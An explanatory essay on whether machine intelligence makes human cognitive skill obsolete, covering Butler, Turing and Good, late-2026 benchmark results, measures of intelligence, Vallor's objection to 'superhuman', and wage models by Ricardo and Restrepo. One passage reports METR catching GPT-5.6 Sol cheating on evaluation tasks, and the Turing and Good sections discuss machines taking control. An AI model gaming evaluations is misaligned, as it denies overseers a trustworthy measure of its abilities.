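# The Value of Human Cognitive Skill Beside Machine Intelligence, and Whether Human Obsolescence Is Planned or Inevitable

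## The question and the ideas it rests on

Human obsolescence is the idea that machines might make people unnecessary, much as cars made working horses unnecessary. The idea is older than the computer, but it has become a practical topic because artificial intelligence (AI) systems now beat people at many tasks once taken as proof of cleverness, such as proving theorems, writing software and working out the rules of an unfamiliar game. Economists, philosophers and engineers all write about obsolescence, but they often mean different things by the word.

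A *cognitive skill* is a trained ability to solve problems by thinking, such as proving, diagnosing, planning or writing. A machine *surpasses* people at a task when it does that task better than the best people do, at a stated cost and reliability. This definition applies to particular tasks, not to people in general, so a claim that machines surpass people can't be checked until it states the task, cost and reliability.

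### Five claims that sound like one

People often run the following thoughts together:

1. Machines are cleverer than we are.
2. So human cleverness has lost its value.
3. So people are obsolete.
4. So machines should make the decisions.
5. And someone planned all this, or it was bound to happen.

Each step needs a premise that the list leaves out. To get from cleverer machines to worthless human cleverness, one has to add that a skill is worth having only when nothing else does the task better. That is roughly true of long multiplication, which hardly anyone pays a person to do. It is false of surgery, because the fortieth-best surgeon in a country still has a full list of patients when the thirty-nine better ones cannot operate on everyone. Whether she would still have patients if she competed with a machine that its owner could copy at will is a harder, economic question. The premise also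 leaves out people who do difficult things for their own sake, such as the members of chess clubs, which stayed open after a computer beat the world champion in 1997.

The claim that people are obsolete depends on a further assumption, that a person's usefulness lies entirely in her cleverness. Someone who can no longer sell her cleverness may still be kind, present, trusted or strong. If "obsolete" means that she no longer *matters*, the claim also depends on the assumption that people matter because they are useful, which is a moral claim that no fact about machines could establish.

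The next step is to machines making the decisions. Being good at decisions is different from having *authority*, the right to make decisions that bind other people. A chess grandmaster may see the winning move on a stranger's board, but she has no right to play it. Anyone who wants to hand decisions to the more capable party has to explain why capability should confer that right.

The claim that human obsolescence is planned or inevitable contains two claims that are in tension, because planners could abandon a plan, whereas an inevitable outcome would happen without one. Showing that obsolescence is planned requires evidence of what particular people intend, while showing that it is inevitable requires something like *technological determinism*, the view that technology follows a fixed course and that society adapts to it rather than choosing it. Although they take the danger very seriously,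 El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) deny in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* that forecasts of machine capability establish an inevitable path, because politics and regulation also shape what companies build.

The philosopher John Gray (2023), in *The human era is ending*, covers most of the chain in one short essay. If hyper-intelligent conscious machines arrive, he writes, humans will be "as obsolescent and useless as sundials and quill pens". A sundial exists to tell the time, so it has little use once a watch does that better. The comparison assumes that people also exist for some purpose, which is far from obvious. Gray's argument rests more on consciousness than on cleverness. He says the West has taught that consciousness makes our species uniquely valuable, and that a conscious machine would end the uniqueness. But something can keep its value when it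 stops being unique, just as a first child matters no less after a second is born.

Gray also disagrees with the chain near its end. He thinks AI has its own momentum and nobody will be in charge of it, so he accepts something like inevitability but rejects the claim that obsolescence is planned. That combination is coherent, and so are many others. Someone could hold that machines surpass every living mathematician and deny all the later claims. The later claims could also come true without the earlier ones, if people handed decisions to mediocre systems because they were cheap.

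### Three kinds of obsolescence

*Economic obsolescence* is the state in which no one would pay a living wage for what a person can do. *Practical obsolescence* is the state in which a person's effort no longer improves any outcome, paid or unpaid. *Obsolescence of worth* is the claim that a person matters less because a machine is more capable.

A judge who retires at seventy is economically inactive, but somebody might still hire her. If nobody would, because a machine now drafts legal opinions for the price of the electricity, she is economically obsolete. She is not practically obsolete if she can still improve a ruling, for example when a former colleague calls about a custody case and she notices that nobody has asked where the grandmother lives. Robbing her would be as wrong as it was when she was a judge, whether or not anyone asks for her help again.

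A person can also have one of these kinds of value without the others. A lift attendant still under contract after push-buttons are installed may earn a living wage for work that improves nothing. A newborn earns nothing and accomplishes nothing by effort, yet hardly anyone concludes that it has no moral worth.

These simple cases show what sort of evidence bears on each claim. Wages and hiring are evidence about economic obsolescence. Testing practical obsolescence requires comparing outcomes with and without the person's effort, and the claim is very hard to establish because a single outcome that she still improves would refute it. Obsolescence of worth is a moral question that even an unemployment rate of 90% would not settle.

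### Butler, Turing and Good

The Victorian novelist Samuel Butler made most of this argument in 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, signed "Cellarius". Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever as animals descend from simpler animals, with usefulness to man in place of natural selection. He then asked who would succeed man as the ruler of the earth, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He predicted that people would become to machines what the horse and the dog are to people, and called the outcome "simply a question of time".

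The letter is at least half a joke (Butler looks forward to the courtship of steam engines). Butler expected people to be subordinate to machines but busy, because the machines would need humans to feed them, repair them and help produce new ones, and would treat them kindly for that reason. This is nearly the reverse of the modern fear that people will become useless. His argument that this future is inevitable is also odd. He calls for the destruction of every machine, then says that if this is impossible, the impossibility shows that our servitude has begun. By this reasoning, a reader who agrees that nobody will destroy the machines has conceded the argument. But people may keep a machine because they want it, which is different from serving it.

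Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computing, took up the theme in 1951 on a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) questions the common claim that you cannot make a machine think for you. Turing expected intellectuals to fear for their jobs. He also thought that machines, once they could think, might surpass humans because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that we should "therefore" expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. This argument is incomplete without some account of how skill turns into power, since cleverer beings do not always end up in charge of less clever ones.

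The version that later writers quote most comes from Irving John Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else after the first ultraintelligent machine.

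Good's claim holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gray omits this condition when quoting the passage, but the neuroscientist Christof Koch includes it in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*. Without it, Good seems to promise that our work will be done, when that promise depends on a problem he has not solved. In 1965 he wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early. By 1998, Gray reports, he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would stop anyone from holding the machines back.

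Good's definition is stricter than his argument needs. It requires a machine that surpasses people at *everything*, but the explosion could start with one that surpasses them only at designing machines. Good also does not specify how much better each new machine would be. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress may level off instead of exploding. In 2025 El Louadi and Ben Romdhane called the explosion theoretical and saw no system capable of improving itself unaided. Machines have since begun to help with design. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and had saved its researchers several weeks. This help covered only one stage of design, well short of what Good described.

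Good's conclusion is also narrower than people often assume, because it concerns only inventing. If he was right, people would become practically obsolete as inventors, but it would not follow that they would become obsolete as judges or parents, or that anyone would be worth less.

### What machines could do by late 2026

In mathematics the change was abrupt. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress. OpenAI's flagship model solved 98% of them at its launch in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. By 22 September it had also solved the last problem that no machine had solved, henry (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet QbitAI in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

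On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Many address questions that mathematicians had left open, unlike test problems, which have known answers. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, or about eleven for every family of results. The average result took about three hours of computing on the scale of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

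About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's collection have a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. OpenAI concedes that some of the others may contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a wrong sign in one proof, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI revised fourteen more. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the collection to prove correct or fixable and some of it to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. The article also reports that one mathematician complained he could not understand the manuscript on one of his own favourite problems.

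Even a Lean proof needs to be checked with care. On 8 September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. A team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports this, along with three more claims that OpenAI made on 26 October. One is that it has proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a rigorous mathematical foundation. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI has not let outsiders see it while a committee of physicists decides what to do with it. It is probably sensible to treat the checked results as real and the rest as promising drafts by an author with a good record.

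Outside mathematics, scores depend heavily on the test conditions. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into a game-like world without instructions and tests whether it can work out the rules and the goal. Human testers solve essentially all of these worlds. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% on the standard set-up, which wipes that reasoning after each move. It also reports lower scores for ordinary work, with 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that asks for whole workflows. Which machine does best also depends on the task. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra leads Epoch AI's overall index of capabilities but trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software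 engineering.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on the central questions of two machine-learning papers that their authors had submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public. For each question, the agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of credit for the model, and time on specialised processors. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers, on a scale from 1 to 6, and gave them a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

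The agents could do the engineering but lacked judgement. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question on this beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and both agents left more than half of their model credit unspent. Other AI tools reviewed the drafts and flagged many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course.

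Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written what they were reading and had already answered the question in their own way. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol gave much the same result. But both models are a generation old, and the limit researchers found in them may not apply to GPT-6 Astra. The contrast with mathematics may hold up better, since a computer can often check whether a proof is right, but none can yet reliably tell when an agent's research question is no longer worth pursuing. Even this is open to doubt, because several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of its 372 families of problems itself. They think these problems are too odd or too specialised for anyone at the company to have thought of. OpenAI did not reply when *Scientific American* asked about it.

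Epoch AI has moved on to a harder test, which Burnham describes in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*. It consists of 68 problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. A system must prove or disprove them on a fixed budget. Most tests of machines report a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same questions. For this test the baseline was zero when Epoch AI chose the problems, because no one had solved any of them.

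## Is human cleverness the standard for problem-solving?

James Watt helped to sell his steam engines by comparing them with horses, and people still rate engines in horsepower. The horse gave engineers a unit but did not limit what an engine could do. Whether a mine was dry did not depend on what had pumped out the water.

The claim that human cleverness is the standard for problem-solving can likewise mean three things. Human performance might be the *unit* for measuring other problem-solvers. It might be the *limit*, so that nothing could solve what people cannot. Or it might be the *criterion*, so that an answer counts as a solution only because clever people found it or would approve it. As the horse example shows, one can accept any of these and reject the others.

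### Defining intelligence with and without people

In 1968 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, defined the field as the science of making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that this way of thinking led the field to build systems that do the tasks without the intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have had the general ability to learn it. A program can play well by searching through huge numbers of positions, so we can't infer from its skill what else it could learn.

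Chollet's best example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It could play only a reduced version of the game, with 16 of the 100-odd characters, and ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release. Minsky's definition is also of little use for tasks that no person can do, because it's unclear what such tasks would require of a person.

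Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, keeps people in the definition for a different reason. Guest defines AI as any relationship in which an artefact appears to do part of people's mental work. An alarm clock qualifies because it took over from the knocker-upper, who was paid to wake people. This definition helps answer Guest's question of whether a tool enhances, replaces or displaces human skill, but it doesn't help compare the problem-solving ability of artefacts such as an alarm clock and GPT-6 Astra.

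Other researchers have tried to take people out altogether. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, and Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, thought such a ranking would fail for machines, because some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude and every new model would shift the scale. They wanted an absolute measure. From many informal definitions they drew one idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as

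$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after everything that has happened so far. A person pressing buttons would qualify.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of the agent's next observation and next reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The sign $\sum$ means that we add up the results for all of them.
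- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, a capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

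Suppose there were only two environments, one that takes 3 bits to describe and one that takes 5. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32, so success in the simpler one would count four times as much. An agent that earned 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.4 in the other would score 0.1 + 0.0125 = 0.1125. With those results swapped, it would score only 0.075.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its next term is 58. Legg and Hutter regard the preference for 10 as part of being intelligent, so their measure rewards agents that have it.

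The formula does not refer to human performance, so it is at least possible to write down a measure of intelligence without a human unit. The measure is hard to use, however. No program can compute $K$ exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. The weights also depend on the choice of reference computer. Switching to another one changes each complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but a change of ten bits alters a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

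*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence. Without it, the measure would need another way to weight environments, because there are infinitely many and they cannot all be weighted equally, so somebody has to decide which ones matter. Legg and Hutter's weighting presumably gives a hospital ward almost no weight, since describing one would take a very long program. Their formula also takes the rewards as given, so it does not assess whether a goal is worth pursuing.

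Chollet thinks it was a mistake to try to define intelligence without reference to people. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, so we reasonably call her fitness general, but it would not help her on the surface of Venus. He argues that every intelligence is likewise general only over some range of tasks, and that human tasks are the only range we can currently assess. Within that range, he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. This definition stops developers from getting a high score just by using more training data.

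Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning also leaves out whether the problem gets solved, which problem-solvers care about. A patient wants the right diagnosis, whether the system learned from ten cases or ten million. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) grants that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet offers his definition as a useful one among several. It supports using people as a unit of measurement, but he says explicitly that there is no reason in advance to treat human efficiency as an upper bound.

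### What happens to a human unit when machines pass it

Chollet's approach led to the ARC-AGI tests, whose third version is the set of unexplained game-like worlds on which GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%. One use of human performance in this test is to select the worlds. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each candidate world, and the designers considered only those that at least two people had solved completely. The statement that people solve 100% of the worlds therefore means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person solves them all.

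The score also depends on human performance. For each level, the scorer divides the number of actions in the human baseline by the number the machine took and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and the machine takes 100, it gets (10/100)² = 1%. Credit for efficiency stops increasing once the machine is 1.15 times as efficient as the baseline, and no world can contribute more than 100%.

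Astra scored higher on the set-up that preserves its reasoning between moves, which the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, than on the standard one, which keeps only the notes the model writes down. The human testers had no scratch pad, but they remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. It is hard to say which set-up is closer to the human testers' conditions, and the human baseline doesn't help because it is the same for both.

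ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on the Provider Adapter, at its highest effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It scored 98.6%. A machine that needed 90% fewer actions than people would score about the same, so the score stops distinguishing between machines once they use fewer actions than people, and ARC Prize had to publish the action counts separately.

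Even those counts don't show that Astra does better than the best people, because the baseline is the median among testers who finished the level. The run cost $17,332, about $315 for each of the 55 worlds in the set, while a human tester cost $12.78 per attempt plus a $5 bonus for each success.

The foundation calls the gap between human and machine intelligence a moving target, and it makes a new test when machines catch up with the old one. Its tests use only tasks that people find easy and machines find hard, so they could never record a machine solving a problem that people can't. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that tests of this kind measure aptitude at one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. A machine that explores differently from people isn't necessarily reasoning badly, and *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*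 (2026) warns against treating human-like efficiency as the definition of good reasoning.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the *time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) to express what AI systems can do in terms of what people can do. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt a set of tasks, and averages their successful times. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half.

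An agent with a two-hour horizon therefore succeeds about half the time at tasks that take such a professional two hours. The agent usually finishes much faster. The figure holds only for the kind of task in the test. In a note on the metric's limits for METR (2026), one of the main authors put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making real cups of coffee at about two minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. One cause is that too few of the tasks are long. When METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks, only 31 took people eight hours or more. The estimates of how long people take are also unreliable. In March, METR (2026) tried to correct for errors in them and found that the best models' horizons might fall by about 30%, though it could not rule out no change or a fall of up to 60%.

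In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating on some tasks. The model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts. It was 11.3 hours if they counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR regards none of these figures as robust.

METR could fix part of this by adding longer tasks, but part of it comes from the nature of the unit. Horsepower works for large engines because a hundred horses can do about a hundred times the work of one. Human cleverness doesn't add up in that way, and a hundred club chess players working together don't play as well as a grandmaster. METR says that solving a thousand one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task. When nobody has managed a task, as with the open Erdős problems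 that Epoch AI now sets for machines, there is no human time to record. The unit works well while machines' abilities are fairly close to ours. Past that point, a count of problems solved at a stated cost is more informative.

### Whether people mark the limit

On some tasks, human ability is clearly not the upper limit. Chollet notes that people can find a nearly optimal short route through a small number of points by looking at the pattern, but when asked for the *longest* route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. The harder question is whether there could be a solution that no person would ever understand, however long they had.

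The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that any mind could understand. His argument draws on the theory of computation. A simple computer can run any program that the most powerful one can, given enough time and memory, and a person with pencil and paper can do at least as much. People create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and Deutsch sees no built-in limit to that process. We may be slow and forgetful, but machines can help with both. He thinks that believing some other mind could understand what we never could is much like believing in the supernatural.

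The weak step in Deutsch's argument is from running a program to understanding what it does. A patient clerk could work through a chess engine's instructions by hand and arrive at a brilliant move without knowing why it was brilliant. With enough paper, she could even simulate a mind that did understand the move, but it doesn't follow that she would understand it herself. Deutsch needs a further premise to reach that conclusion, and the theory of computation doesn't supply it.

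The philosopher Colin McGinn takes the opposite view in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. Monkeys are closed to much that people understand, and McGinn sees no reason to think humans evolved without similar limits. He suggests that we are closed to whatever property connects the brain with consciousness. We get our concepts of experience by introspection and our concepts of the brain through the senses, and he thinks neither source can give us the concept that would link the two, though another kind of mind might understand the connection easily.

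The comparison with monkeys is weaker than it looks, because we can at least ask how the brain produces experience, while a monkey can't ask what an electron is. People have also developed ideas, such as curved space-time, that are far removed from anything they perceive. McGinn replies that we understand the hidden parts of physics by extending concepts drawn from perception, and that no such extension would explain consciousness. He may be right, but our failure to solve the problem so far is poor evidence that we never will.

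Chollet's examples of human specialisation are relevant to the dispute but don't settle it. He points out that people are very good at puzzles in two dimensions, manage three with difficulty, and are effectively helpless in four. But mathematicians routinely work in four dimensions, using algebra to handle what they can't picture, which favours Deutsch's view. Chollet says in a footnote that tools and cooperation widen our range only incrementally and still fall short of universality, but he doesn't argue the point there.

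Neither McGinn's view nor Deutsch's gives much support to the idea that humans set the limit of problem-solving. If McGinn is right, the limit belongs to human minds, and other minds may not share it. Deutsch's view rules out a machine with a higher *kind* of understanding than ours, but a machine could still reach every answer before we do.

People might be unable to follow a solution in practice simply because they read too slowly and remember too little. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to settle whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² are all the same colour. This becomes impossible once the numbers reach 7,825. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, and someone reading a thousand characters a minute without sleeping would need some 380,000 years to finish it.

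People do understand the strategy of that proof, which is to divide the colourings into cases and rule them all out. A harder case would be a solution whose strategy was too long for anyone to hold in mind. A large team could check every piece without any member following the whole. Someone might find a shorter version, but one may not exist. Legg and Hutter mention the mathematical result that most long strings of symbols have no short description. If the best way to run a chemical plant turned out to be a long, irregular list of settings, there might be no simpler explanation of why it worked. One can agree with Deutsch about what people could understand in principle and still expect that nobody will ever understand many solutions.

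### What makes something a solution

A proof is valid if each step follows from the axioms or earlier steps by the rules of the system, no matter who wrote it. The Lean checker gives the same result for a file whether a graduate student or GPT-6 Astra wrote it. Problems outside mathematics also set conditions, and whether an answer meets them depends on the answer and the world. For example, whether a vaccine prevents measles doesn't depend on who designed it.

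People chose the rules of proof, and they can disagree about which rules to adopt. Constructivist mathematicians, for example, reject proofs that show a number exists without giving any way to find it, so they and their colleagues can disagree about whether the same argument proves anything. Once two people have agreed on the rules, though, cleverness cannot make an invalid step valid.

A better objection is that solving some problems requires a particular effect on people. A joke has to make somebody laugh, and an explanation has to make somebody understand. Human reactions are part of the criterion for these problems, but human skill isn't, since an audience can judge a joke that none of them could have written. Whether a problem has been solved therefore depends on exactly what the problem was. The mathematician who complained that he could not understand OpenAI's manuscript on one of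 his favourite problems may soon have a checked proof. That will be enough if he wanted to know whether the statement was true, but not if he wanted to see why.

Validity also doesn't determine which problems are worth working on. A computer could correctly add up the digits in every telephone directory ever printed, but the total would be of no use to anyone. In Prospect, the philosopher Sasha Mudd writes that human intelligence seeks answers to questions we have posed ourselves, and that these questions come from what we care about. She adds that none of this is true of present AI. The measures of intelligence fit her account fairly well, since the environment supplies the rewards in Legg and Hutter's formula, and a system that plays ARC-AGI-3 must discover a goal that a designer set.

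Mudd's claim about AI may be going out of date if mathematicians are right to suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of its own problems. But a problem is worth solving only if something is at stake for someone. That someone need not be human or clever. A cure for foot rot is worth finding for the sake of the sheep, and a toddler's earache is a problem worth solving for the sake of the toddler. So purposes do belong in the standard for problem-solving, but they are the purposes of whoever has the need, and human cleverness carries no special weight.

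### Vallor's objection to "superhuman"

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI methods, defines superhuman AI as a system that outperforms people on "a vast array of tasks". The philosopher Shannon Vallor, in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, objects that being superhuman means having human powers and more. Superman qualifies because he loves, grieves and doubts as people do. Nobody calls a cheetah superhuman for outrunning people. Vallor argues that AI systems lack consciousness, feeling and moral understanding, so solving problems faster does not make them more than human. In her view, calling them superhuman implies that completing tasks is all there is to being human.

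Vallor says that when she raised this objection with Bengio at a conference in 2023, he asked whether she didn't think her brain was a machine, and why silicon could not perform the same computations. His reply doesn't answer the objection, because even if a machine could one day do everything a brain does, it wouldn't follow that beating people at a list of tasks amounts to doing everything a brain does.

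A better reply is to drop "superhuman" as a noun but still compare machines with people at particular tasks. Calling a program superhuman *at chess* means that it beats the best players, and implies nothing about its inner life or ours. An engineer needs this kind of comparison to assess a system that might break into computers, since a break-in does the same damage whether or not the intruder feels anything. Vallor shares the worry about powerful and unreliable systems, but objects that it can be stated without the word "superhuman". She is right, because "surpasses the best people at finding software flaws" is clearer. Her objection doesn't depend on machines being bad at tasks, so their progress since she wrote has not refuted it.

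Vallor also claims that talk of superhuman AI corrodes the way people see themselves. This is a psychological claim, and her evidence for it is mostly anecdotal. She reports that when someone points out that ChatGPT is only generating expected patterns of language, an audience member will often answer, "But so are we."

She is more persuasive about what the word "task" leaves out. A father who plays with his daughter is using his intelligence, but he isn't trying to finish the game in as few moves as possible, and a machine that played it better would not have done what he was doing. A narrower list of tasks leaves out more of these uses of intelligence. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". That may be a sensible description of a product, but as a definition of intelligence it has the odd result of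 counting paid childcare but not care for one's own child.

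## What human skill is worth in the market when machines have it too

The fortieth-best surgeon in a country has patients because the thirty-nine better ones don't have time to treat everyone. Even if an owner can copy a machine, the copies can do only so much work as long as chips and electricity are limited. Economists who expect people to keep finding work often start from this limit and from comparative advantage, an idea David Ricardo published in 1817.

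In Ricardo's theory, a producer has a *comparative advantage* in a good if she gives up less of other goods to make it than anyone else does, even if she is worse at making everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 100 reports or 50 diagrams, while a person can make 1 report or 2 diagrams. The machine is better at both, but it gives up two reports for each diagram it makes. The person gives up only half a report, so she should make diagrams. Her two diagrams save the machine 2/50 of an hour, which is enough time for four more reports. If she had spent the hour on reports, she would have added one.

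Both sides can therefore always gain by trading at some price, but she may not be able to live on it. Nobody will pay more for the two diagrams she makes in an hour than for the 2/50 of a machine-hour that would produce the same ones. If a machine-hour costs $1, she can charge at most 4 cents an hour. If it costs $500, she can charge up to $20. Her skill and the machine's are the same in both cases, so the scarcity of computing power sets the ceiling on her pay.

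In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin describe a hopeful version of the argument in which advanced machines surpass us as much as we surpass ants. Even then, humans and machines might trade usefully, because the machines would have better things to do with their time. But people don't hire ants, partly because arranging the deal would cost more than the ants could contribute. Someone who can earn at most 4 cents an hour has the same problem, since an employer would spend more than that explaining which diagram she wanted.

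### Restrepo's model

A wage of 4 cents might still buy a decent life if machines made everything else very cheap. To find out, one needs a model of the whole economy. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, builds one on two assumptions. One is that for every kind of work there is some finite amount of computing, possibly enormous, that would replace a person doing it. The other is that the total amount of computing grows without limit. He writes the amount of work of kind $\omega$ that gets done as

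$$X(\omega) = L(\omega) + \frac{Q(\omega)}{\alpha(\omega)}$$

where $L$ is the human labour that goes into it, $Q$ is the computing power, and $\alpha$ is the computing power needed to match one unit of human labour. Work that only a person could ever do would have an infinite $\alpha$, which his first assumption rules out in the long run. He includes physical work by letting computers control machinery and counting the energy as part of $Q$.

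Restrepo distinguishes *bottleneck* from *supplementary* work. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, and if it doesn't, its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while everything else grows, without its price becoming exorbitant. He suggests crafts, hospitality and literature as examples, and adds that the work of academic economists may be another.

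Restrepo shows that machines eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people produced energy, its supply would be fixed, because the number of people is fixed in his model, while machines produced more and more of everything else. Energy would become so valuable that somebody would move computing power into producing it. Comparative advantage still determines where people should work, but it doesn't reserve any essential line of work for them. He points out that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one makes both goods and sets their relative price. In the example, a firm with a million machine-hours would make diagrams as well as reports, and the person would have to match its price.

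For a skill that competes with machines in this way, the wage settles at

$$W(s) = A \times \mathrm{CEU}(s)$$

$A$ is the extra output that one more unit of computing would produce, which in the example is the price of a machine-hour. CEU stands for "compute-equivalent units", the computing needed to replicate the most demanding work that someone with skill $s$ can do. An hour of her diagrams would take 0.04 machine-hours to replicate and an hour of her reports 0.01, so her CEU is 0.04. People in supplementary work that machines don't do earn less than this formula gives, because at a higher wage it would be worth automating their work.

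Since wages settle at a fixed level while the economy keeps growing, labour's share of income falls towards zero. If people's work is equivalent to 100 units of computing and machines supply another 100, workers receive at most half of all income. Once machines supply 9,900 units, workers receive at most 1%, even though nobody's pay has fallen.

Judging by Restrepo's figures, labour's share of income could take a while to fall. He puts the economy's present computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains can perform 8 × 10²⁵ operations a second, about 80,000 times the capacity of all computers. But a machine may need far less computing than a brain to do the same job, as a pocket calculator does for long division, and labour's share would then fall much sooner.

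A small share of a huge economy can still be a good income, and Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as in an economy without such machines. If 1% of the workforce moved to a region that banned the machines and produced what people produced before, they would earn the old wages. But in a competitive economy, labour already goes where it produces most, so the move can't raise output. Those workers must already earn at least the old wages.

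The argument has two gaps. It compares wages with those in an economy that has no computing power, so it doesn't show that workers would earn more than they do now. The region without machines would also need land, and its farmers might have to outbid data centre owners for it. Restrepo grants that the argument for wages fails if something like land is scarce. He replies that wages and rents *together* would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But tenants don't own the land, and they need the wage most. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, likewise find that scarce factors that can't be reproduced may worsen a decline in wages.

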